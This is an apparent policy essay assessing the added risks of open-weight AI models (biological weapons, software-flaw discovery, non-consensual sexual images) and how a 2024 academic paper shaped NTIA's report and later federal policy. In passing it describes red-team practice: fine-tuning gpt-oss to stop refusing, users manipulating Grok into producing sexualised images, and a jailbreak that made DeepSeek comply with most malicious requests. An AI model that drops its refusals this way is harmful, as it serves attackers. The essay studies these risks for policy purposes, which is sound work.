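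The results are quite different for tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices worked for up to 13 hours on written problems relevant to biosecurity. Those who could use models did much better than those who couldn't on nearly every task, and on several they outscored the experts. The models often scored even higher on their own, so the novices weren't getting as much out of them as they could have.

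Models also do very well on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions published in 2025 about practical problems in virology laboratories. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8 percent, while expert virologists averaged 22.1 percent on questions matched to their specialities. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that by November 2026 a model called Beam was among the highest scorers on the questions that don't involve images. These scores show that models contain knowledge that was previously hard to gain outside a laboratory. They don't show that a novice could use it, and Hong and colleagues' trial is a good reason to doubt that most novices could.

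AI companies have nevertheless started to treat their models as dangerous in this respect. OpenAI rates a model's biological capability as "High" if it could give novices meaningful extra help creating known biological threats. In June 2025 its executives said they expected forthcoming models to reach this level, according to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025). In July OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as High. By September 2026 Anthropic was treating Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached a similar threshold for existing weapons.

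The companies treated models as High and took precautions before they had proof that the models met the definition. No published trial shows that novices can make a weapon with one of these models. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* said it wasn't acceptable to "wait and see" whether an attack happened before choosing safeguards. OpenAI was applying this reasoning to its own closed models, whereas NTIA had declined to apply it to open weights, where it would have meant restricting what other people could publish.

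### What open weights add

All of these trials measured help from AI in general. NTIA had to decide whether publishing the weights makes things worse, which requires a different comparison:

| Comparison | What it measures | Trials with people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People with a model and the internet against people with the internet alone | Help from AI in general | Mouton and colleagues; OpenAI; Hong and colleagues |
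| People with an unrestricted open model against people with a closed model and its safeguards | Help that open weights add | Apparently none |
| People with a new open model against people with an older one | Help that another release adds | A small one comparing Beam with Kimi K3 |

The Beam trial found no statistically significant difference, but it was small, so it has the same weakness as the studies from 2024.

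The early studies contain hints about open weights. One of the two models in the RAND exercise refused to answer many detailed questions, and the teams that had it went back to Google. In OpenAI's trial, the biologists had a special version of GPT-4 that didn't refuse, while the students had the ordinary one and spent a fair amount of time trying to get around its safeguards. The biologists' accuracy improved more than three times as much as the students'. This may be because their version answered everything, or because they knew what to ask. It would be useful to know which, since anyone with open weights can remove the refusals, but the trial can't separate the two explanations.

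The most careful public test of an open release is OpenAI's, done before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. The test compared models' benchmark scores and didn't involve novices in a laboratory. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* assumes an attacker with technical skill and at least a million dollars' worth of computing. The researchers rewarded the model for complying with dangerous requests until it almost never refused, then trained it further on biology problems and on searching the web.

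The resulting model scored one point higher than OpenAI's closed o3 on one biology test and lower on the others. It was also worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High, and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that the company's safety group reached the same conclusion about the altered gpt-oss. On tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, the altered model scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's open R1-0528 model with web search. The researchers hadn't given the other open models the same hostile training, so the real difference may have been smaller.

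This is good evidence that one release added little risk in August 2025, but it isn't evidence that open models in general add little. The researchers warned that small increases could add up over a series of releases, and said developers should also consider absolute risk.

Open models have since had more than a year to improve. If they are usually a few months behind closed ones, the best open models of late 2026 are very probably more capable overall than ChatGPT Agent was in July 2025. This is an inference from overall benchmarks, and biology could be an exception. But if it is right, people can now download models about as capable as one that OpenAI thought needed special safeguards, and can remove any safeguards built into them.

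The missing safeguards also matter more as models become more useful. The developer's loss of control makes little difference until a model can give real help with a weapon. The risk from open weights can therefore grow even while open models remain slightly worse than closed ones.

### Software flaws

Kapoor and colleagues had judged that open models added little risk in the automatic discovery of software flaws, and NTIA called the added cyber risk unclear. The evidence at the time fitted both views fairly well. In April 2024 Fang and colleagues, whose work NTIA cited, tested whether AI agents could exploit 15 known flaws when given descriptions of them. GPT-4 exploited 87 percent, and the open models tested exploited none. NTIA also mentioned a report that criminals had used Llama 2 in an attempt to steal employees' login details, so open models were of some use to attackers. But the model's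 reported role was to help write malicious code, which Kapoor and colleagues had left for a separate analysis.

The low verdict still looked reasonable in August 2025. OpenAI's researchers trained gpt-oss on hacking challenges, and it scored below o3 on every cyber test. Neither model could break into the researchers' simulated computer networks without hints. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* attributes most of the failures to general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach too soon, rather than to a lack of security knowledge. Later models could therefore improve at hacking just by getting better at long tasks.

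In *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, Clubic (2026) reported that the year's total had passed 100,000 by mid-November, and that the security firm VulnCheck credited most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4 percent while the total more than doubled, so attackers were exploiting more than twice as many flaws as the year before. Some of the rise may come from better records, and the figures don't show which attackers used AI.

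The low-risk verdict depended on defenders having better access to the best tools and investing in them, and on the balance between attack and defence not changing dramatically. The evidence for the first condition is still fairly good, because closed models remain ahead. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that the best open models in October were about as good at cyber tasks as the best closed models of March or April.

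Investment has been uneven. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security. Microsoft can pay people to check and install that many repairs, but the volunteers who maintain much of the world's open-source software often can't. Infosecurity Magazine reported on a critical review by VulnCheck of the flaws that Anthropic had found with AI and listed publicly. VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. Some of the 4,866 may have been fixed without anyone updating the list, but people were still clearly finding flaws much faster than they were repairing them.

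That backlog is the main reason to doubt the assumption about attack and defence, because many of the flaws may still be unfixed when open models become able to find them. This doesn't show that open weights have already caused many attacks. Criminals can also misuse closed models, and nobody seems to have measured how many attacks depended on open ones. But the argument that the risk is low now needs evidence that defenders are fixing the flaws before open models can find them.

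### Sexual images of real people

Later evidence on NCII has mostly confirmed the 2024 judgement. In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute counted almost 35,000 downloadable versions of open image generators adapted to depict particular people. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. About 96 percent of the versions depicted women, and many showed signs that their makers intended them for NCII. Making a version took as few as 20 pictures of the person and about 15 minutes on a good home computer.

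The download count doesn't measure how many harmful images people made, and some people will have used these models for other things. But it covers the kind of specialised model that Kapoor and colleagues had wanted governments and platforms to act against. Most of the models were on Civitai, which banned models of real people in May 2025 under pressure from payment companies. The ban made these models harder to find, though people could still share the copies they had.

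Closed models have turned out to be less reliable than the 2024 comparison assumed. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X got Grok, a closed model from Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women in photographs and post the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Kapoor and colleagues were right that a company which runs its own generator can refuse such requests, but that only helps if the company chooses to refuse. xAI restricted the feature within weeks after a public outcry, which the developer of an open model couldn't have done.

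The main new federal law is the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025. It criminalizes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and since May 2026 platforms have had to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The law applies whichever kind of model produced the images, and it does not restrict publishing weights. The British government introduced a bill in February 2025 to ban AI tools made for producing CSAM. Both measures follow the approach that Kapoor and colleagues preferred. The Take It Down Act's removal rule is too recent to show whether it has reduced the harm, and it does little about images that people share privately.

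### Less time between closed and open models

NTIA's plan to watch closed models for warning signs depends on the policymaking runway, the time before open models catch up. NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* cites comments that gave quite different figures for it. Unlearn.AI, which makes AI for clinical trials, estimated six months to a year. Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, pointed to two open models that had caught up with GPT-3.5, one after about eight months and the other after about ten. The Center for AI Policy gave the longest estimate, a year and a half.

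The longer estimate was about right for the best models of the time. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, the first open model to perform about as well on most benchmarks, 16 months later, in July 2024, a week before NTIA published its report.

By late 2026 the lag was much shorter. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used benchmark scores to compare the best open models with the best closed ones available to the public on December 3:

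| Estimate | Lag between closed and open models |
| --- | --- |
| Unlearn.AI, 2024 | 6 months to 1 year |
| Stability AI, 2024 | About 8 to 10 months |
| Center for AI Policy, 2024 | About 18 months |
| Raschka, December 2026, best open model (Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China) | About 3 months |
| Raschka, December 2026, best American open model (Amazon's Ergo) | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026, cybersecurity only | 6 to 7 months |

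The estimates use different methods, and a model can do better on benchmarks than in real work, so the true lag may be longer than three months. Companies also have stronger closed models that they haven't released, and officials would have more time if they could test those models early. But for any given task, officials now seem to have much less time than most commenters expected in 2024.

Suppose again that a rule takes nine months to write and bring into force. If open models lag closed ones by 18 months, officials could study a dangerous new ability in closed models for nine months before they had to start on the rule. If the lag is three months, open models would have the ability six months before the rule took effect, even if officials started the day the closed model came out. For cybersecurity, the rule would be two or three months late.

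Good evidence also takes time to gather. Hong and colleagues began their trial in late June 2025 and published the results in February 2026, almost eight months later. That was quick for such a large experiment, but longer than any of the lags estimated for late 2026. By the time a trial like this shows that a closed model is dangerous, people may already be able to download a similar one. Officials can get results much sooner from a test like the Virology Capabilities Test, but such tests seem to overstate what a novice could do in a laboratory.

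A short lag therefore makes a policy of waiting for evidence much riskier than it was in 2024. Watching closed models can still work if officials test them before release and decide in advance which results would justify which response. NTIA recommended preparing in this way but set no thresholds. Restricting weights often wouldn't work, because the strongest open model is Chinese and an American rule on publication wouldn't stop its developer. Fixing software flaws faster and checking orders for dangerous biological materials would help no matter which country a model came from.

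### A verdict on each risk

These verdicts concern the risk that open weights add, which is usually smaller than the risk from AI as a whole:

| Risk | 2024 | Late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biological weapons | Unproven and probably small. NTIA was right that nobody had shown a serious added risk, but wrong to state that no model gave any uplift. | Still unmeasured, but probably larger. Models seem to give novices modest help, and people can remove an open model's safeguards. |
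| Discovery of software flaws | Low, as Kapoor and colleagues judged. NTIA's "unclear" was reasonable for cyberattacks in general. | Probably no longer low. Defenders have a head start of about six months but aren't repairing flaws fast enough to rely on it. |
| NCII and CSAM | Considerable, as both Kapoor and colleagues and NTIA found. | Still considerable. Closed models can also cause the harm on a huge scale, but their developers can stop it. |

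## How much the academics changed the federal position

In July 2024, NTIA advised leaving open weights alone for the time being and gathering better evidence, which was close to what Kapoor and colleagues had wanted in February. One explanation is that the academics gave NTIA the test that decided the matter. An agency that asks only how much risk open weights add will find that, for most dangers, nobody knows, and will tend to keep its existing policy. Another explanation is that NTIA would have kept that policy anyway, and the academics supplied a respectable way of describing it.

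The evidence comes mostly from documents that show what NTIA asked before the Princeton–Stanford paper came out, whom it cited afterwards, and who else was pressing for the same result. No official seems to have said publicly that the paper changed the recommendation. The closest statement is NTIA's remark that it based its findings "in large part" on the public comments and events.

### What NTIA used the paper for

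Of the 286 endnotes in NTIA's report, 14 cite the paper directly and another quotes a commenter who cites it. No other study or comment is cited as often. The Center for Democracy & Technology's comment, CDT (2024), is next with 12. RAND's comment has nine, RAND's exercise on biological attacks has four, and Seger and colleagues' paper has three, plus one through a commenter. RAND's work as a whole has 14 if a web page about water planning is included.

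The 14 notes support quite different things:

| What NTIA used the paper for | Endnotes |
| --- | --- |
| Defining marginal risk | 2 |
| Doubts about how much open models add to cyberattacks and disinformation | 3 |
| The finding that open models make NCII and CSAM worse | 2 |
| Benefits for competition and research | 5 |
| Limits to those benefits | 2 |

In ten of the 14, the paper is NTIA's only source. NTIA also used parts of the paper that don't favour openness. It relied on the paper for its firmest finding of harm and quoted the paper's warning that open developers don't see how people use their models.

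Counting notes is a crude measure of influence. Five of the 14 notes come from a single page about research and development, where NTIA put a note on almost every sentence. Officials can add a citation after they have made up their minds, or pick up an idea at a meeting and never cite anybody for it. NTIA's central finding, that the evidence on marginal risk was too thin to justify restrictions, is very close to the paper's main finding, but NTIA cites no source for it.

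NTIA doesn't cite the paper in its pages on foreign relations or in those on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where it relied on RAND's exercise instead. It also doesn't cite the paper anywhere in the policy chapter, where it weighs restriction against monitoring and makes its recommendations. If the paper had decided the outcome, NTIA would probably have cited it there.

The policy chapter does cite other work by the same people. NTIA cites their comment for the claim that restrictions could hamper research. It also twice cites an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, "AI safety is not a model property", when it argues that the best place to reduce a risk may not be the model weights. The essay is the academics' most visible influence on the recommendations, and a count of citations to the paper would miss it.

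### The authors' own comment

The authors also wrote to NTIA. Stanford HAI's *Response to NTIA's Request for Comment on Dual Use Open Foundation Models* (2024) is dated March 27, the last day for comments. It covers the same seven kinds of misuse as the paper, but has five steps instead of six because it treats existing attacks and existing defences together.

According to the Open Source Initiative's roundup of the submissions, *Compelling responses to NTIA's AI Open Model Weights RFC*, the academics wanted the government to prioritize understanding marginal risk and to base its policies on it. If that summary is fair, they gave marginal risk a larger role in their comment than in their paper, where they conceded that it can't settle whether to release a model because the benefits matter too.

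The comment may also have affected NTIA's wording. It defines marginal risk as how far open models "increase risk relative to closed foundation models or preexisting technologies like search engines". This definition drops the paper's limit to intentional misuse, as does the one NTIA uses for its report as a whole. NTIA quotes the comment in the endnote on the page where its own definition appears. But NTIA had to cover bias and accidents, so its staff could easily have dropped the limit on their own.

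Kapoor spoke at NTIA's launch event in December 2023, which CDT hosted. Two CDT staff members, Kevin Bankston and Miranda Bogen, were co-authors of the paper. NTIA doesn't name participants in its public events, so its report can't show what the authors told officials at the launch or whether they took part in another event.

### What NTIA was already asking

NTIA issued its request for comment on February 21, 2024, six days before the paper's date. It asked how people could use open weights to create or worsen security risks, and how those risks "compare to those associated with closed models" and to those from "other types of software systems and information resources".

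These two questions are essentially the paper's two baselines. The word "marginal" doesn't appear in the request, but anyone who answered both questions properly would have done a good part of a marginal-risk analysis. NTIA also had some influence on Kapoor and colleagues, who cite it for their definition of an open model.

So NTIA didn't need the paper to think of the comparison, but it may have needed the academics' earlier work. Bommasani and colleagues' Stanford brief, which contained most of the argument, had been out for ten weeks, and NTIA cited it in the request. However, it cited the brief for a different point, that open models let more outsiders check how they work.

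The comparison with closed models is also fairly obvious. Senators Blumenthal and Hawley had used it to criticize open release in their June 2023 letter to Meta, so it doesn't by itself lead to the academics' conclusions.

### The seventeen commenters on marginal risk

NTIA wrote that commenters "generally agreed" that it should analyse marginal risks and benefits. In support, endnote 30 quotes 17 submissions, including those of Meta, Microsoft and the US Chamber of Commerce. All 17 use the word "marginal", although NTIA hadn't used it in the request and comments were due only five weeks later. This shared wording is the best evidence that the academics supplied the vocabulary, because their brief and paper are the most likely source for so many organisations.

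The 17 didn't all want the same policy. GitHub told NTIA that the evidence of marginal risk didn't justify government restrictions, and NTIA reached nearly the same conclusion four months later. BSA, a software trade association, wanted officials to consider specific policies only as they came to understand the marginal risk better. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security accepted the idea of marginal risk but still wanted export controls ready for use. Trivedi and Meysenburg (2024), in *Comments of New America's Open Technology Institute*, wanted agencies to study precisely what risk open models add instead of discussing risk vaguely. People who disagreed about policy could all use the term, which helps explain why it spread, but their shared use of it is weak evidence that they agreed on the decision.

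The 17 submissions weren't independent of one another. One came from the paper's authors, and five more came from organisations with links to them: CDT, GitHub, Meta, Mozilla, and the AI Policy and Governance Working Group. The working group (AIPGWG 2024) quotes the paper's definition of marginal risk word for word. Hugging Face, EleutherAI and the Open Source Initiative also had people among the authors and sent NTIA their views, though endnote 30 doesn't quote them.

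| Who sent the comment | Linked co-authors of the paper | NTIA endnotes citing the comment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CDT | Kevin Bankston, Miranda Bogen | 12 |
| Hugging Face | Yacine Jernite | 8 |
| Mozilla | Victor Storchan, of Mozilla AI | 6 |
| AI Policy and Governance Working Group | Alondra Nelson, of the Institute for Advanced Study, which published the comment | 5 |
| EleutherAI | Stella Biderman, Aviya Skowron | 4 |
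| GitHub | Peter Cihon | 4 |
| Meta | Joelle Pineau | 2 |
| Open Source Initiative | Stefano Maffulli | 0 |

Some endnotes cite several of these comments at once. Altogether, 30 of the 286 cite at least one.

Two more of the 17 drew on the academics' work but had no evident connection to them. The Johns Hopkins centre cites Kapoor. Richards (2024), writing for the Chamber of Commerce, links to the paper's project page, just after linking to an earlier study by another co-author, Peter Henderson. Outside the 17, SIIA (2024), a software industry association's comment, cites Bommasani and Kapoor. Reason Foundation's *Comment to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration* cites the paper by title but gives the web address of the December brief.

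That leaves nine of the 17 whose quoted passages show no connection with the academics. Some of the nine had probably read them too.

Persuading a trade association is one of the ways a paper is supposed to affect policy, and the association's support is evidence that the paper had influence. But that support isn't a separate reason to think the test is right. When many of a test's supporters either helped develop it or are repeating the views of those who did, their number is better evidence of how widely those views spread than of the test's merit.

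### Were the authors outside experts?

Fourteen of the paper's 25 authors listed a university or the Institute for Advanced Study as their main affiliation. Nine worked for organisations that release, host or campaign for open models or open software. The other two were Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence and Alex Engler, who did the work while at the Brookings Institution. None listed OpenAI or Anthropic, which keep their strongest models closed, or GovAI, which produced some of the best-known arguments for caution.

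The authors disclosed their affiliations on the first page of the paper, with a note that its views don't necessarily reflect those of their employers. NTIA was less clear when it quoted the paper on the limits of open models, attributing the words to "some academics". That description fits the two lead authors and most of the others, but a reader wouldn't guess from it that one author worked at Meta, which had more to lose from a restriction than almost anyone.

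This shouldn't count much against the paper where other people can check the work. Anyone can read the seven studies and see whether the authors graded them fairly. The finding on NCII also went against the interests of companies that release and host open models. Staff at these companies know things about how models spread that a university researcher may not, so leaving them out would have meant losing that knowledge.

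The authors' affiliations matter more for their advice on the burden of proof. Whether a lack of evidence should favour release depends on which mistakes are worse, a judgement that readers can't check against data. Someone whose employer publishes weights may in good faith judge those mistakes differently from someone who works on pandemic preparedness. NTIA had good reason to treat the paper as expert work, but much less reason to treat the paper, CDT, GitHub, Meta and Mozilla as independent sources that agreed. The same caution applies to the praise that followed the report, since Bankston, who welcomed it on CDT's behalf, was a co-author of the paper.

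### Other reasons to leave open weights alone

Many people who wrote to NTIA opposed restrictions for reasons that had little to do with marginal risk. Mozilla and CDT drafted a joint letter from civil-society groups and researchers that praised the benefits of openness. According to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that signed it, the letter also urged caution about export controls. In its own filing, R Street asked NTIA to let open-source AI develop without "arbitrary limitations" on its capabilities, which is a reason to oppose a ban that doesn't depend on the six-step framework.

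The companies were mostly on the same side. Databricks, IBM, Intel and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz stressed innovation or competition. Google, which keeps its strongest models closed, called the benefits of open models profound but warned that the models could speed up harms such as deepfakes. OpenAI didn't ask for a special restriction on open weights either.

In May 2024, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect federal networks and critical infrastructure, also sent NTIA a sympathetic response. In the passage NTIA quotes, CISA said that responsibly developed open models were likely to be "less susceptible to harms and misuse" overall than models the public can't audit. The passage is mainly about harms that a model's users don't want, such as a security flaw in a power company's software, so it has less bearing on deliberate attacks.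 But NTIA would have found it awkward to recommend a ban partly on cybersecurity grounds after the government's own cybersecurity agency had written this.

Staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, published a post on open-weight models on July 10. They compared the models to open-source software and expected similar benefits, including more competition and lower costs. The post came out 20 days before NTIA's report, so it probably didn't affect the recommendation much, but it suggests that NTIA's thinking was typical of the administration at the time. Neither passage that NTIA quotes from these agencies mentions marginal risk.

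NTIA saw arguments both for and against openness in the competition with China. Chinese laboratories had used the design of Meta's Llama models to train their own, and open weights could help a rival's army. But if American open models were available, other countries might use them instead of Chinese ones. NTIA named South Korea, Taiwan, the Philippines, France and Poland as economies that actively supported open models, and thought that working with them could strengthen alliances. It also doubted that a restriction would work while other countries kept publishing. On balance, these considerations seem to have favoured openness, and NTIA made the whole argument without citing the paper.

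The First Amendment also made a quick restriction on open weights unlikely, though it didn't rule out every restriction. CDT spent about eight pages of its comment on the issue, and Mozilla and the Abundance Institute also argued that the First Amendment could protect the publication of weights. Another commenter, G. S. Hans, pointed out that companies could cite *Bernstein v. United States*, a 1990s case about publishing encryption software. NTIA also cited Alan Rozenshtein, who argued that there is no general First Amendment right to distribute weights. NTIA thought that a rule based on what a model can do, such as evade human control, would face fewer challenges than one based on expression.

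Some of this pressure came from the same organisations that had helped write the paper, so the pressure and the paper aren't completely separate explanations. Alan Davidson, the head of NTIA, had worked for both CDT and Mozilla before he joined the government. This doesn't show that he had decided in advance. In NTIA's February press release announcing the request, he said that making powerful tools accessible "also poses serious risks". But officials who already knew and respected these organisations would have heard the case for openness even without the paper.

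### Without the paper, would NTIA have restricted weights?

The academics almost certainly did not change the federal position. Open release was already the policy, no agency appears to have proposed a rule against it, and most of the cautious commenters didn't want an immediate restriction.

The evidence of harm would also have been just as thin if the academics had not written about it. Without their papers, an official who wanted a restriction might have relied more on studies such as the one by Gopal and colleagues on biological weapons. But NTIA would surely still have found RAND's exercise, whose result pointed the other way.

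The best argument for a larger effect is that the academics changed the mood in Washington before NTIA began to write. When the report came out, Davidson said there had been a strong narrative about risk a year earlier. The academics had held workshops, written the December brief and spoken at the launch, and any effect on officials' assumptions wouldn't appear in the endnotes. However, companies and civil-society groups were also making their case that year, and people were using Llama 2 and other open models without any obvious catastrophe. Outsiders have no good way to separate these effects.

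Internal documents might show how much the academics changed the federal position. If an early draft of the report recommended restricting some models, and officials used the paper to argue against that recommendation, the academics would deserve much more of the credit or blame. No such draft seems to be public.

### Would NTIA have used the same test?

The academics clearly made a difference here, though the February paper may not have been essential. The December brief had already introduced marginal risk, and the authors could have sent their comment without publishing the paper. Without any of this work, NTIA would probably still have compared open models with closed ones and with other technology, because it had asked commenters to do so. But it might have treated the comparison as one consideration among many instead of building its definition of risk around it.

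The academics also wrote only part of the test. NTIA's condition that a risk must be greater than it is for smaller AI models isn't in the paper's definition. It is much closer to CDT's comment, which said officials should also compare open models with smaller ones that carry similar risks and are much harder to control. CDT's staff overlapped with the paper's authors, so the influence still came from the same circle, but through an advocacy group's submission.

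NTIA also made the comparison with earlier open models compulsory. The academics therefore don't deserve all the credit for the test or all the blame for the way risk can build up over a series of releases.

NTIA also left out most of the method, though it adopted the definition of marginal risk. It discussed several of the same matters, such as existing defences and the difficulty of getting materials, but it didn't work through the six steps for any danger. Doing so would have required it to write down its assumptions, and it might then have noticed that its claim about weapons uplift went further than its evidence.

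### Would NTIA have treated NCII differently?

NTIA would have covered the subject in any case. It had already mentioned in its request for comment that a lack of monitoring could make synthetic intimate images easier to create. It also had evidence from other researchers and charities, including David Thiel's studies at Stanford, the Internet Watch Foundation's report on AI-made child abuse imagery, and a comment from Thorn, a child-safety group. This evidence would have been enough for NTIA to say that open models were making the problem worse.

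They would have been less help in showing that openness itself was to blame. NTIA cites only the paper for its statement that open models add risk beyond that of both closed models and existing technology. It applies the statement to CSAM as well as NCII, although it describes the paper's argument in an endnote as specifically about NCII. Without the paper, NTIA would probably have described the same harm in vaguer terms, and might have put less emphasis on the fact that developers of closed models can refuse requests for such images.

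The practical result would have been about the same, because the image generators were outside the report's scope. The paper therefore seems to have had its clearest effect on a finding that did not change the recommendation. Officials who only wanted to justify openness could have left that finding out, so its inclusion is some evidence that NTIA took the analysis seriously.

### Would NTIA have proposed monitoring?

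NTIA would very probably have produced much the same plan without the paper, since most of the plan has other origins. Before the paper came out, NTIA had asked commenters whether they could estimate the time between the release of a closed model and that of an open one with similar performance. That interval became the plan's policymaking runway. NTIA had also asked about better ways to measure risk, and about the frameworks in which AI companies commit to act when a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. Its files of warning signs and thresholds closely resemble those frameworks.

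The idea of audits came from NTIA's own earlier work. In a separate March 2024 report on AI accountability, NTIA called independent audits "central to any accountability structure" and recommended requiring them for high-risk systems where needed. Executive Order 14110 already made some developers report their safety tests to the government. For the general approach of monitoring, setting triggers and revising the plan, NTIA cited research on making decisions under deep uncertainty. Some of that research comes from water management, where engineers plan reservoirs and flood defences for a climate they can't predict, so the endnotes include a RAND page about water planning.

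The academics wanted governments to fund independent research on the risks, and NTIA recommended this. The AI Policy and Governance Working Group went further and asked for agencies to carry out marginal-risk assessments themselves and use them when deciding what to buy. NTIA recommended that the government do its own research, but it didn't recommend using the assessments in purchasing decisions.

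## Whether later federal policy kept the reasoning or only the conclusion

No federal decision since July 2024 appears to have restricted the publication of open weights. Officials could have reached that result for other reasons, so the reasons they gave are better evidence of whether the academics' influence lasted. Officials who reasoned from marginal risk would reconsider the policy if open models started to add more danger.

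### The export rule of January 2025

On January 13, 2025, a week before Biden left office, the Commerce Department put model weights under export control for the first time. *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a rule from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), would require companies to get a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with exceptions for allied and partner countries. BIS didn't think any existing model had reached that level, according to a summary by the law firm WilmerHale, *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025).

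BIS was acting on a forecast, citing an April 2024 Department of Homeland Security study that found advances in AI might make weapons of mass destruction easier to develop. This is close to the precautionary argument that NTIA had declined to apply to open weights six months before BIS acted.

BIS also exempted open weights from its AI diffusion rule. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) assured developers that the rule did not inhibit publication "in any way". The forum post *The Open-Weight Paradox* quotes BIS's stated reason in the rule, that the benefits of unlicensed publication "currently outweigh the risks posed by those models". Milbank's *BIS Issues New Rule Expanding Controls on Export, Reexport and Transfer* (2025) gives the same reason. Another law firm's account, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final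 Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), attributes the exemption to the smaller size of open models. That can't be the whole explanation, because the exemption had no size limit.

According to BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), the rule also excluded closed models less powerful than the best open model. BIS reasoned that nobody planning to threaten national security would bother to obtain the weights of a weaker closed model. This is marginal-risk reasoning in reverse, with open models as the baseline and a closed model as the one being assessed.

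The BIS rule has the same weakness as NTIA's comparison with earlier open models. BIS measured a model's power by the number of operations used to train it. If the best open model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a company could export a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ without a licence, although that is twice the threshold. If a Chinese laboratory then published a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶, the company could also export any closed model trained with less than that. Each larger open release would loosen the controls on closed models, regardless of how well the open model performed.

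A third exemption let companies freely export closed models built from an open one, provided the extra training stayed below 10²⁵ operations or 10 percent of the total, whichever was higher.

BIS's rule is the best evidence that later policy kept the reasoning in NTIA's report. BIS was already writing controls on model weights and could easily have included open ones, but it weighed the risks and benefits and decided not to. However, BIS and NTIA are both part of the Commerce Department and were acting under the same administration, so the rule doesn't show that the reasoning could persuade other policymakers.

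On May 13, 2025, two days before the rule's main requirements were due to apply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it, so companies never had to comply. The rule had exempted open weights, and they remained unrestricted after the announcement.

### The revoked order and the AI Action Plan

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025. This ended the requirement that developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the government, which was one of the few ways officials could have learned about a dangerous model before its release. It didn't affect the right to publish weights, which the order had never limited. Three days later, Trump signed a second order that required officials to review what agencies had done under the first and to write an action plan for American leadership in AI, but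 it didn't discuss open weights.

The plan came out on July 23. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) has a section headed "Encourage Open-Source and Open-Weight AI", which gives these reasons:

- startups can use open models without depending on one supplier;
- businesses and governments can use them with sensitive data that they can't send to another company;
- academics need access to weights and training data for rigorous experiments;
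- open models could become global standards in parts of business and research, which gives them "geostrategic value", so the leading ones should rest on American values.

The White House left the decision to publish "fundamentally up to the developer" and wanted the government to create a supportive environment for open models. Kapoor and colleagues had already made versions of its first three arguments for open models in 2024, but these arguments are common, so the overlap is weak evidence that anyone in the White House had read their paper. The White House's section on open models doesn't compare their risks with those of closed models. In effect, it repeats the benefits the academics listed without applying the test they had proposed for the risks.

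The plan separately called for tests of advanced models for national security risks, such as cyberattacks and weapons. It also called for institutions that receive federal research money to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their customers. Customer screening is the kind of defence outside the model that the academics had favoured. But the White House didn't say what test result, if any, would justify keeping a model's weights private.

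Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) called the support for open models unexpected, because some members of the administration worried that China was benefiting from shared American knowledge. The argument for open models also concerned China, since other countries might otherwise build on Chinese models. Officials seem to have disagreed mainly about which policy would help the United States compete.

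The White House plan also gave NTIA the new job of bringing companies and others together to get small and medium-sized businesses to adopt open models. In 2024 the agency had recommended a system for spotting dangerous open models.

### What became of the monitoring plan

NTIA had wanted the government to collect evidence on each danger, compare it with thresholds and act when a threshold was crossed. Officials have done some of the collecting:

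| What NTIA recommended | Position in late 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Warning signs and thresholds for each danger | None published |
| Estimates of the lag between closed and open models | Occasional, when the government tests a particular model |
| Audits of leading closed models | Voluntary |
| Testing of some open models before release | American open models reportedly exempt from the government's review |
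| Restrictions or other measures once a threshold is crossed | No public threshold to cross |

Most of this work falls to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the Commerce Department renamed from the US AI Safety Institute in June 2025. CAISI tests models for security risks, but it is also tasked with assessing the state of international AI competition, the adoption of foreign AI systems, and "malign foreign influence" through the use of adversaries' models. These are reasonable things for a government to study, but they are different from the question of how much open weights add to the risk of an attack.

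CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025. The best American model beat DeepSeek V3.1 on almost every benchmark, with the largest gaps in software engineering and cyber tasks. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

The second result mostly compares how carefully different developers trained their models to refuse. It is weaker evidence of marginal risk than it looks, because users of any open model can remove the refusals. A model's capability once it stops refusing is a more useful measure of marginal risk, and DeepSeek was behind on that measure.

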